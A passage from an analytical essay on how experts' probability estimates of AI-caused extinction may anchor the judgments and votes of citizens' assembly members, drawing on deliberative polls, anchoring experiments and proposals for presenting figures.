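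The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40% for a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low human well-being. A briefing could therefore make the same 22 people look deeply divided or nearly in agreement, depending on which question it reported. In Cameron's study of climate forecasts, students relied more on their own first guesses when the experts disagreed, so the choice of question could affect how much members learn from any of the figures.

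Figures may still have an effect after long deliberation. Like the Harvard experts and unlike most members of an assembly, these forecasters had considered opinions before they began. They were also hearing figures from opponents. For both groups, a change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative future developments. The institute thought trust in peers' reasoning was a more likely explanation for this than a desire to conform. An assembly member with no settled view may find it easier to trust an expert witness than these forecasters did.

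### Deliberative polls on AI

Several deliberative polls have covered AI policies and uses, but not extinction. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* consulted 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. That law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare or housing, but not generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The organisers compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

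An earlier event, which Stanford ran with Meta in 2023, did cover generative AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave, including how human-like they should be and which sources they should use. According to the final report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024), some opinions changed substantially, and the gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed. A later forum by the lab was about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured them for low-risk tasks and became more open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as asking the user to approve each action.

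In Norway, researchers held deliberative polls in June and September 2022 on three uses of AI by public authorities: settling refugees, deciding on parole and choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) compares 118 people who deliberated with a control group of 89 who did not. On a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support), average support for using AI in parole decisions rose from 3.6 to 4.5 among those who deliberated and stayed between 3.4 and 3.5 in the control group. Support for the other two uses rose almost as much, according to the paper's supplementary material.

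The Norwegian result is stronger evidence of an effect than the Harvard one because the Norwegian study had a control group. But its participants read information material, talked in small groups and questioned experts, and the estimate measures the combined effect of all three. If the material contained a striking statistic, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the extra support came from it.

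No published deliberative poll appears to have asked participants, before and after deliberation, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The closest study is the Harvard study, whose participants were not a random sample and did not discuss the subject in small groups. There is therefore no direct evidence of how much an expert's figure changes the judgments of participants in a deliberative poll.

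The way deliberative polls use their briefings suggests that a probability figure might have the most influence when it appears in a summary or video. In its polling on California, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab put a short summary at the start of each long briefing and played videos of about five minutes. It asked people to read the whole document but told them not to worry if they ran out of time. A figure in the summary or video would probably reach nearly everyone, while the explanation of who gave it and what it meant might reach only those who read on.

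### Estimates of other risks

A trial about prostate cancer screening came closer to the experiment that is missing for AI, because it randomly assigned participants and asked them for numerical risk estimates. Thomas, Glasziou and colleagues (*Deliberative democracy and cancer screening consent*, 2014) recruited men aged 50 to 70 on Australia's Gold Coast. The men drew slips of paper to decide who would join a two-day community jury. The jurors and the men not chosen all received factsheets on the PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer.

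The 12 jurors also received more detailed documents and heard from three experts. A neutral scientist explained the background, a urologist emphasised the benefits of screening and a specialist in medical evidence emphasised the harms. The jurors questioned the experts, thought about screening overnight and discussed it the next day. The 14 men in the control group received only the factsheets.

In the version they first submitted to the journal, Thomas and colleagues report asking jurors and controls how many men out of 1,000 will be diagnosed with prostate cancer during their lives, and how many will die of it. On deaths, six of the 12 jurors went from a wrong answer to the right one, compared with one of the 14 controls, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Eight jurors were right after the jury, and eight were still right three months later. On diagnoses, the jurors had no clear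 advantage. Eight were right after the jury, but only five were right three months later.

Six men from the control group later attended a jury of their own, and about two-thirds of them could then choose the right answer on deaths. This supports the first result, though the sample is very small. Thomas and colleagues removed both questions when they revised the paper, so these results deserve more caution than the published ones. In the published paper, they report that the jury made men less inclined to have the test and that this change also lasted three months.

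The prostate trial shows that lay people can learn a risk figure during a deliberation and remember it, at least for a while. Because its questions had correct answers, the researchers could tell that a juror who changed his estimate to match the evidence had learned something. Researchers could not make the same judgment about a member of an assembly on AI, because nobody knows the correct probability of extinction.

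Like Harvard's ranges, the trial's had a problem, but at the high end instead of the low end. The highest answer on diagnoses was "more than 25" in 1,000, so a man who thought the number was 30 would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 300.

Other deliberations on health or safety measured something other than probability estimates. In *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* (Mosconi, Colombo and colleagues, 2016), 15 Italians received a booklet and spent two days with experts. The share who would recommend the PSA test to a relative fell from 60% to 15%. This change is much larger than the one at Harvard, but it is a change in the advice people would give, and the study had very few participants and no control group.

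Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in which people rank risks instead of estimating them. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan et al., 2001) explains that earlier ranking exercises had described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether other groups would produce the same rankings. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay et al., 2001) reports a test in which 218 risk managers ranked the dangers to pupils at an invented school, both alone and in groups. The managers ranked the dangers as wholes and by their separate attributes, and the two procedures gave reasonably consistent results.

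*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) later compared a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey. If an assembly ranked AI against pandemics and nuclear war, its rankings might depend less on the response format than probability estimates do, because in the surveys of graduates the ratio between two risks stayed fairly stable while the probabilities fell sharply. But a ranking can't show whether members think the risk is 0.4% or 25%, so it would miss much of the effect of quoting one figure rather than the other.

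### Why a change cannot be traced to one number

Suppose an assembly's average estimate of the probability of AI extinction is 10%, its briefing quotes an expert figure of 25%, and the average afterwards is 16%. Members have moved, on average, six of the fifteen percentage points between their first estimate and the expert figure. That is a weight of 40%, almost exactly the mean weight in the advice experiments. The expert figure could have caused this shift, but so could a persuasive witness, discussion at the tables or news that members saw outside the assembly.

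Answering twice can also change people's answers. The first questionnaire gets members thinking about extinction and shows them a response scale, which may contain anchors. Some will try to be consistent the second time, and others may assume the organisers expect them to change their minds. Members who drop out can also shift the average, even if nobody who stayed changed an answer.

Outside events matter more when an assembly lasts for weeks. Even without a deliberative poll, people in Norway reported knowing more about AI in 2023 than in 2021, probably because of ChatGPT. An assembly that met over several weekends in September 2026 might have raised its estimates because of Hubinger's post, regardless of what its briefing contained.

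A control group can remove some of these explanations, depending on what its members do:

| What the control group does | Explanations it removes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both questionnaires only | Repeated questions, outside news | The figure, the arguments, discussion |
| Also deliberates, but on another subject | The general effects of taking part | The figure and everything else specific to AI |
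| Deliberates on AI with a different figure | Everything the two groups share | The figure and any reactions it sets off |

Stanford's polls and the Norwegian one used the simplest kind of control group. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used a version of the second kind in *DeliberationBench*, a study of chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policies before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the policies, and the rest discussed travel. Changes of opinion in the policy group resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, but the travel group showed no sign of this. The resemblance therefore came from discussing the policies, not from answering twice or using a chatbot.

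Hewitt and colleagues treat opinion change in deliberative polls as a standard for acceptable influence, because participants hear balanced experts and change their minds for reasons they endorse. An expert's probability figure in the briefing could be an exception if it acts as an anchor. If members move towards a figure of 25% just because they read it, an organiser would still see a typical deliberative change, and a chatbot that moved people in the same direction would look acceptable by that standard.

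In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, answers were also slightly less spread out after deliberation. A shared figure can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of ten people who read the same briefing.

Some organisers might try to separate the causes by asking for estimates after the briefing, after each witness and after the discussion. This would at least show when the estimates changed. If most of the change happened before anyone spoke, the discussion could not have caused it, although the briefing's arguments might have. But if Hogarth and Einhorn's model is right, the extra questionnaires might create a recency effect.

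The Harvard results allow a limited check for a figure's influence without a control group. If everyone had moved 39% of the way towards a quoted 95%, people who started at 12.5% would have reached about 45% and jumped two ranges, while people who started at 70% or higher would have stayed in the same range. Less worried people would then have been more likely to change their answers, but participants' first estimates did not significantly predict who changed. This is weak evidence against a strong pull towards a single high number, but with only 89 people and seven ranges, a weaker pull could easily have gone undetected.

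The surest way to measure the figures' effect is to give different figures to people who are otherwise in the same position. An organiser could do this within one assembly by randomly assigning some tables to read 0.38% and others 25%. Members at the same table influence one another, so if 200 members sat at 20 tables of ten, and a tenth of the variation in their answers was between tables, they would provide about as much information as 105 people answering alone. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, so an effect as small as the corrected average in the legal experiments could easily be missed.

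The organiser would have to keep both figures out of the sessions that all members attend until every table had given its estimates. Members could then see the two figures together before voting, so that nobody based a recommendation on only one.

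## From estimates to recommendations

Assemblies vote on policies, and a member whose estimate rises from 5% to 11% may still vote the same way. Few anchoring experiments have measured decisions as well as estimates. In two medical experiments that did, estimates changed greatly without a matching change in choices.

### Doctors who changed their estimates but not their treatment

*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiments on HIV infection and blood clots mentioned earlier. After considering a figure of 1% or 90% and estimating the risk, participants chose what to do about it. The patients could advise the sexual partner to do nothing, take herbs, see a doctor, have an HIV test or start preventive drugs. The doctors could wait, order scans, admit the patient to hospital or prescribe an anticoagulant.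 The researchers scored each person by the most aggressive option they ticked.

Both patients and doctors gave much higher estimates after considering a figure of 90%, but they did not choose more aggressive treatment. This is odd, because in both experiments people who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive treatment.

Among the doctors, the anchor correlated with the estimate at 0.51, and the estimate correlated with treatment at 0.46 after allowing for the anchor. If the anchor affected treatment only through the estimate, its correlation with treatment should have been about 0.23 (0.51 × 0.46), but it was −0.01. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because with about 175 usable answers the experiment had roughly an 85% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23. The patients' experiment is much less informative because the same calculation gives an expected correlation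 of only 0.12, which would go undetected about four times in five with a sample of 81.

One possible explanation is that anxious doctors give higher estimates and also treat more aggressively. Estimates and treatment would then be correlated even if neither influenced the other, and shifting a doctor's estimate with an arbitrary number would not change the treatment.

Brewer and colleagues prefer an explanation based on scale distortion. A doctor who has just considered 90% finds her own estimate of 50% low, so she sees less need to treat. But considering 90% also brings signs of a clot to mind, which makes her want to treat more, and the two effects cancel out. Among doctors who gave the same estimate, those who had seen 1% did choose slightly more aggressive treatment, although the anxiety explanation also fits that pattern. If citizens react this way, a member who puts the probability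 of AI extinction at 10% might find that alarming after reading 0.4% and reassuring after reading 50%.

The options may also have hidden an effect. For about two-thirds of the doctors, the most aggressive option was a test. A blood clot in the lung can kill, so a doctor might sensibly order a scan whether she thinks the chance of one is 23% or 53%. Her estimate could therefore change a lot without changing her decision.

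Some of the doctors read that a patient advocacy group would review their answers. This changed neither their estimates nor their treatment choices. De Wilde and colleagues found that groups anchored less when they were held accountable, but the doctors' results suggest that an assembly shouldn't rely on public scrutiny to protect its members' estimates from anchoring.

An expert figure might influence choices more than these anchors did. Nobody had told the doctors that 90% came from a specialist, so the number gave them no reason to treat. But a member who hears 25% from a researcher she trusts may conclude that the danger is greater than she thought, and vote accordingly.

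Some recommendations are numbers, and these are probably easier to anchor. Jurors awarded more when plaintiffs asked for more, and shoppers bought more when supermarkets advertised goods at five for a dollar instead of 20 cents each, though the offer may have suggested a normal amount to buy. The first length someone proposes could strongly influence an assembly deciding how many months a pause should last, even if the extinction figures have little effect on whether the assembly wants a pause.

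### Weak responses to probability

Someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be should care five times as much about a 5% risk as about a 1% risk. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that emotion also drives such choices, and that theories based on calculation alone leave this out. If members vote according to how much they dread extinction, a change in their estimates may have little effect on their votes.

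Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people respond less to changes in probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. On their account, moving from impossible to possible, or from almost certain to certain, has a large effect, but changes in between matter little. A member might therefore react similarly to estimates of 5% and 25%, but very differently to LeCun's "effectively zero".

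In one experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When they were sure to receive their choice, 35% preferred the kiss, but when they had only a 1% chance of receiving it, 70% did. The kiss seemed to keep more of its appeal than the money did as the probability fell.

The result did not replicate. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in Many Labs 2, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, from an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and marks it as failed. A kiss is also a poor stand-in for extinction. The electric shocks in the title are closer to a dreaded outcome, but Many Labs 2 did not test them.

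*Valuing Money and Things* offers another reason, not dependent on emotion, why people might respond weakly to probability. People can easily work out that a 10% chance of $50 is worth about $5, but a kiss has no number to multiply, and neither does extinction unless someone converts it into expected deaths. So there are two plausible reasons to expect assembly members to respond weakly, but the best-known experiment behind the first has failed its only large test.

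A high figure could also affect votes by changing what members think of AI's benefits. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large studies that replicated an earlier finding that people who learn a technology is riskier also judge it less beneficial, even though nothing about its benefits has changed. If the same happens with AI, an alarming briefing could make members think that a pause would both prevent more harm and give up fewer benefits.

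### When nearly everyone already agrees

The audience at Harvard also said whether they agreed with a statement from Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed before the talk and 96% agreed after it, a rise from 83 people to 85. Their estimates of the risk rose considerably more, but agreement with the statement had little room to rise because only six people did not already agree.

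People with very different estimates of the risk agreed with the statement. Before the talk, 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or more, so at least 32 of the 83 people who agreed must have put it lower. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement. The median estimate in Rethink Priorities' survey a month earlier was 15%, far below the Harvard audience's 50%.

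This is consistent, because even a 1% chance of extinction could be reason enough to agree with the statement, which doesn't ask anyone to give anything up. A briefing that lowered members' estimates from 25% to 1% might therefore leave their support for such a statement unchanged, and an organiser could wrongly conclude that the briefing's figure had no influence.

Strength of agreement had more room to change, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Overall support also has more room to change when it starts lower. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed with the statement. Support would probably also start lower for a proposal with an obvious drawback, such as a pause that delays new medicines.

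### Agreement without action

People can agree that extinction is a priority and still care more about other effects of AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

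Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, and only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

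The method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations and were looking for messages that mobilise people. They measured preferences between messages, not petitions signed. They also did not vary the probability of extinction, so the study does not test the effect of expert figures.

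The ranking is still relevant to an assembly that chooses its own agenda. Members might raise their estimates after reading an expert figure but then spend their time discussing jobs and children, in which case the figure would not influence any vote.

### Where estimates lie relative to thresholds

Suppose an assembly votes on a pause, and each member supports it if her estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is above some threshold. Of 100 members, 20 start at 1%, 30 at 5%, 30 at 15% and 20 at 50%. The briefing quotes one expert figure, and every member moves her estimate 30% of the way towards it.

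If the briefing quotes 0.4%, the four groups end at 0.8%, 3.6%, 10.6% and 35.1%. If it quotes 25%, they end at 8.2%, 11%, 18% and 42.5%. The assembly's average is 11.5% in the first case and 18.8% in the second, whatever the threshold. But the number of votes for a pause depends heavily on the threshold:

| Members support a pause above | Votes with no figure | Votes after 0.4% | Votes after 25% |
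|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 12% | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With a threshold of 10%, quoting 25% turns a tie into a large majority, while quoting 0.4% changes nothing. With a threshold of 12%, quoting 25% changes nothing and quoting 0.4% reduces votes for the pause by 30. With a threshold of 20%, neither figure changes any votes.

We can work out which members a figure could sway. If *w* is the weight they give it, a member will support the pause if her first estimate was above this cut-off:

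cut-off = (threshold − *w* × quoted figure) ÷ (1 − *w*)

With a threshold of 10%, the cut-off is 14.1% when the briefing quotes 0.4% and 3.6% when it quotes 25%. The choice of figure therefore decides the votes of members who started between 3.6% and 14.1%, and 30 members started at 5%. With a threshold of 20%, it decides the votes of members who started between 17.9% and 28.4%, but no members started in that range. Both ranges are about 10.5 percentage points wide, so the number of votes that change depends on how many members start within them. In a real assembly, estimates would be less clustered, so votes would change more gradually.

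The result also depends on how much weight members give the expert figure. If they moved 39% of the way toward it, as people did on average in the advice experiments, then with a threshold of 10%, 20 of the 100 members would vote for a pause after being given a figure of 0.4%, and all 100 would after being given 25%.

The result also depends on the scale on which members shift their estimates. If they moved 30% of the way in log-odds instead of percentage points, the 10% threshold would produce 20 votes for a pause after the 0.4% figure and 50 after the 25% figure. The difference would still be 30 votes, but the sceptical figure would now cause it. With a 20% threshold, there would be no votes for a pause after the low figure and 20 after the high one.

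Members' thresholds will depend on how harmful they think the policy is and how much of the risk they think it would remove. Suppose a member considers a pause as bad as a 5% chance of extinction and thinks it would halve the risk. She would favor a pause if she put the risk above 10%, because half of 10% is 5%. If she thinks a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, her threshold is 50%, and a witness who explained how governments could verify a pause might influence her more than any probability figure.

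Cheaper policies should have lower thresholds. If members supported independent safety tests whenever they put the risk above 1%, at least 80 of the 100 would vote for them whichever figure the briefing quoted. The choice of figure could therefore change the result of the vote on a pause but not the vote on testing.

Many people won't have such a definite threshold. Those who respond mainly to whether the danger is real may support a pause as readily when experts put the risk at 2% as when they put it at 20%.

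### Reasons in assembly reports

Assemblies often publish reasons for their recommendations, and these might show whether a probability figure influenced the assembly. This is hard to tell in two reports from February 2026, because neither cites a probability of extinction.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. Before the assembly, 63% of 734 people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members chose five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a label for human creations and a task force on cybercrime. The preamble calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their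 own, but the members did not choose loss of control as one of their five issues.

That outcome fits the message tests and an earlier finding by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP, 2023), whose participants cared more about good governance than about specific risks. But it may also reflect what the Swiss members heard. The main expert presentation covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. An assembly that had heard from Hubinger might have chosen different issues, whether or not he gave a number.

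The second report, Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), came from a group that deliberated for five weeks about the risks of AI. Its recommendations rely on experts' arguments and reputations. The group cites Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as wanting urgent attention to AI's basic goals. Hinton also persuaded some members to oppose publishing models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computer. The group decided that pausing development until AI could be redesigned would be ideal but "unrealistic", because people already use AI so widely. A higher extinction probability might not have changed that conclusion, because the members already supported the purpose of a pause and doubted only that it was feasible.

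Even a report that cited "a 25% chance of extinction" would show only that somebody found the figure useful for explaining the recommendation. Members might have settled on a pause first and then looked for support, or a facilitator might have added the number while drafting. If the briefing had quoted both 0.4% and 25%, a report that mentioned only 25% would suggest that the majority preferred that figure, but perhaps because they already wanted a pause.

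A final report that doesn't mention a figure is equally hard to interpret. Few of the estate agents in Tucson named the listing price as a main consideration, although it had clearly influenced their appraisals. Notes or recordings of the discussions would be more useful than the report, because they could show whether members cited a figure before or after they first supported a policy. Better still, an organiser who gave tables different figures, as proposed earlier, could also have each table vote before its members saw both figures.

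The assembly's published estimate could also influence people outside it. Brewer and colleagues pointed out that a doctor might pass an anchored estimate on to a patient, who then acts on it. In the example with a 20% threshold, the members cast 20 votes for a pause whichever expert figure they read. But if their report included their average estimate, ministers would read 11.5% in one case and 18.8% in the other, and might treat that number as the public's considered judgment.

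## Ways to present expert figures that reduce anchoring

Organisers who quote experts can still choose how to present the figures. Psychologists have directly tested two remedies for anchoring. Asking people for reasons why a number might be wrong usually reduces its influence, but warning them about anchoring usually doesn't. The evidence on quoting several figures is patchier. Organisers could also record members' own estimates first, vary the order of the figures or print them in more than one unit, but the evidence for these methods comes mostly from experiments with other aims.

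### Asking for reasons against a figure

If people mostly recall evidence that fits a number they have just seen, asking them for evidence against it should partly correct the imbalance. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a dented, ten-year-old Opel to their workplaces and asked what it was worth, supposedly to decide whether to repair it. He told some of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and others 5,000. He told half of the experts that a friend thought 2,800 was too low or 5,000 too high, and asked them for arguments against the price.

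*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 1,221 British public managers and employees. Participants set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance, each time after seeing a low or a high number. Before answering, half of them gave two reasons why the number was wrong.

| What people judged | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap after giving reasons | Reduction |
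|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Deadline for emails | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Performance out of 100 | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

The gap shrank in every case but never disappeared. The figure for the car is the least certain, because each of its four groups had only 15 people.

Some of the reduction may come from hints rather than from thinking of reasons. The mechanics heard that a friend disagreed with the price, and the British participants learned whether their number was too high or too low. An organiser can't tell participants whether a 25% estimate for AI extinction is too high, because nobody knows.

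A smaller experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer points to a further problem, which is that listing reasons can shift people's estimates without reliably reducing anchoring. They asked 31 students for the probability that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that the opposition would nominate Oskar Lafontaine. The students first considered 20% or 80%, which the researchers described as random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. Estimates from students who listed reasons for and those who listed reasons against differed by almost a full standard deviation, compared with 0.65 standard deviations between students who had seen 80% and those who had seen 20%. But among students who had listed the same kind of reasons, those who had seen 80% still gave higher answers than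 those who had seen 20%, and listing reasons did not reliably shrink this gap.

So listing reasons shifts estimates in the direction those reasons support, whether or not the number has already distorted them. If a briefing quotes only 25% and every member has to list objections to it, the organiser is in effect asking the whole assembly to make the sceptics' case. The researchers concede that the technique can make an accurate judgment less accurate when there was no bias to correct. Members who argue themselves out of an expert figure may also discard useful information it contains.

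A fairer version would ask each member for one reason why the figure might be too high and one why it might be too low. This may be less effective, though, because Nagtegaal and colleagues specified the direction after earlier research found that this worked better than asking for reasons in general. They also asked for only two reasons, since people who struggle to think of more may decide that the number was right. In an earlier experiment on hindsight bias, listing two reasons reduced the bias, but listing ten did not. The exercise takes only a few minutes, so an assembly could make time for it even if the benefit is modest.

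### Warnings

Warnings are easy to give, but they have mostly failed to reduce anchoring. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that people remained just as anchored after a warning, even when told which way the number would bias their answers. A later experiment with 48 people suggested that warnings reduced anchoring on numbers people had thought of themselves, but not on numbers supplied by someone else. Expert figures are supplied by someone else, so this result gives organisers little reason to expect warnings to help.

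The finding that warning people about anchoring reduces it has not replicated well. Röseler and colleagues (2024) ran three replications with 657 people and found no evidence that a warning reduced either kind of anchoring they tested. The online FORRT replication atlas entry *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also lists a 2021 attempt that found evidence against the effect.

These failures plausibly occur because a person can't correct for an anchor without knowing how far it has moved her, and people can't observe that in themselves. A member who reads "beware, this figure may influence you" might not adjust her estimate at all, or might adjust it so much that she disregards what the expert knew.

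Separating the experts' figures from the question, for example by putting them on the previous page of a questionnaire, doesn't seem to reduce anchoring much. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports an experiment in which a page break between the number and the estimate had little or no effect.

### Several figures or a range

Bystranowski and colleagues thought several prominent numbers in a legal case seem to limit the influence of any one of them, although most of their comparisons of this kind were not statistically significant. In *Variations on anchoring* (2019), Bahník, Houdek and colleagues gave people two numbers that pulled in opposite directions. The second seemed to be the one that influenced their estimates, so two opposing figures don't simply cancel out.

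A range has the different advantage of showing members how much experts' answers vary, which a single number hides. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. At least a quarter of the experts were therefore below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A reader who saw only the two medians, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, would probably think the two groups' answers overlapped very little.

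The writer still has to decide which figures to include. For example, 0.38%, 3%, 5% and 25% average 8.3%. Adding Irving's 50% and Williams's 70% raises the average to 25.6%, and the writer could defend either list as "a range of expert views". One safeguard is to publish a selection rule before collecting any figures, such as using the latest result from every survey or tournament with a documented method. The rule would still favour some views, but the writer could not adjust it after seeing the numbers.

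A long list also has drawbacks. Readers who see experts disagree may fall back on their own first guesses, as Cameron's students did, and some will remember only the highest figure.

### Proposals with indirect support

Members could write down an estimate before they open the briefing, so that they have a number of their own to weigh against the expert figure. But people in the advice experiments usually made a first estimate too, and they still moved 39% of the way to the adviser's figure on average. That average doesn't show whether they would have moved further without a first estimate.

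Writing down a number first may also make people too attached to a guess that is worth little. The answer options could influence the guess, as they did in the surveys. But organisers need first estimates to measure any change, so most assemblies that want to study the effect will collect them.

Private estimates have a clearer benefit during discussion. In the earlier example of three members who stated their estimates in turn, the average depended on who spoke first. If they had written down their numbers and revealed them together, nobody's initial estimate would have influenced anyone else's.

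Organisers could also have half of the small groups read the low figure first and the other half read the high figure first. This stops the order from biasing the assembly as a whole, but it does not protect any individual. The citizen who averaged percentages in the earlier example finished at 13.7% or 9.8%, depending on the order. If every member averaged as she did and half read the figures in each order, the assembly's average would be 11.7% and both figures would count equally. But if these members supported a pause whenever they put the risk above 12%, half would vote for it and half against because of the order alone.

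With four witnesses there are 24 possible orders, too many for most assemblies. Four orders are enough to let every witness speak once in each position: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The main difficulty is that different groups have to hear the witnesses in different orders, so the witnesses can't address the whole room at once. Organisers would need recorded or written statements, or witnesses willing to go from table to table.

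The last proposal is to print each probability in more than one unit, such as "0.38%, or about 1 in 260". People react differently to percentages and odds, so showing both might keep either one from dominating their judgment. *50 Years of Anchoring* found that numbers have a weaker pull when they measure a different quantity, but that doesn't help here because 0.38% and 1 in 260 are the same quantity. Readers may also use only the unit they find easier.

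Showing probabilities in two units may help more when members give their own estimates than when they read the briefing. If a member types 2%, the questionnaire could display "1 in 50" and let her confirm or change her answer. The graduates who gave a median of 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in the next might have noticed the conflict if they had seen both versions together.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) makes a related suggestion, to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike. A reader, Stan Pinsent, proposed asking first for the rough size (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, say, or between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing it down. Unlike the lightning comparison, this doesn't depend on what people know about lightning. The comparison could also itself anchor people,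 because psychologists create anchoring by asking whether something is higher or lower than a given number. An organiser who uses such comparisons could give different ones to different groups and check whether the answers follow them.

### Whether to quote numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would solve the problem by keeping extinction probabilities out of policy decisions. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction:

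- Past cases. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for AI extinction.
- A reliable model. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit and how the energy of an impact grows with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
- Personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

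A forecaster with a good record still needs to explain their probability for a very unlikely disaster, because accuracy on elections and wars can't show who is right about such events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one forecaster always gives the exact probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

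Their political argument is that governments owe the public reasons when they restrict what people may do, and that a guess doesn't count as one. This also applies to an assembly, which usually has to explain its recommendations. They want forecasters to publish a clear account of their method and evidence with every forecast, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. But they think surveys that just collect researchers' guesses are misleading and that policymakers should ignore them. A briefing writer who agreed would have to leave out the best-known figure, the 5% median from the 2023 survey.

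One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want the restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't a finding about AI, and members of an assembly might prefer to put the burden on AI companies.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger defends the numbers by arguing that people who debate these risks rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Holding a congressional hearing on extinction risk, for example, implies that the risk is big enough to be worth the time, but speakers rarely say how big they think it is. If experts and accurate forecasters have published their probabilities, someone can say "I am much less concerned than the people in this report" and explain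 why. He thinks disagreement is harder to discuss without that reference point. He compares the figures to inflation forecasts, which researchers have collected since the 1960s.

The comparison with inflation is weak in one respect, since governments publish the actual rate and everyone can see who was wrong. Karger admits that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. He says the experts and forecasters might both be wrong, but "we can at least start from here". Anchoring means starting from a number, so the figures may make disagreement clearer but also pull everyone towards them.

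However, leaving the numbers out would not make a briefing neutral. If a witness calls the risk "meaningful", members will supply very different numbers of their own. Khan called herself an optimist while putting the risk at 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their limit near 0.015%. So even they needed a rough number to explain their objection to the word "optimist".

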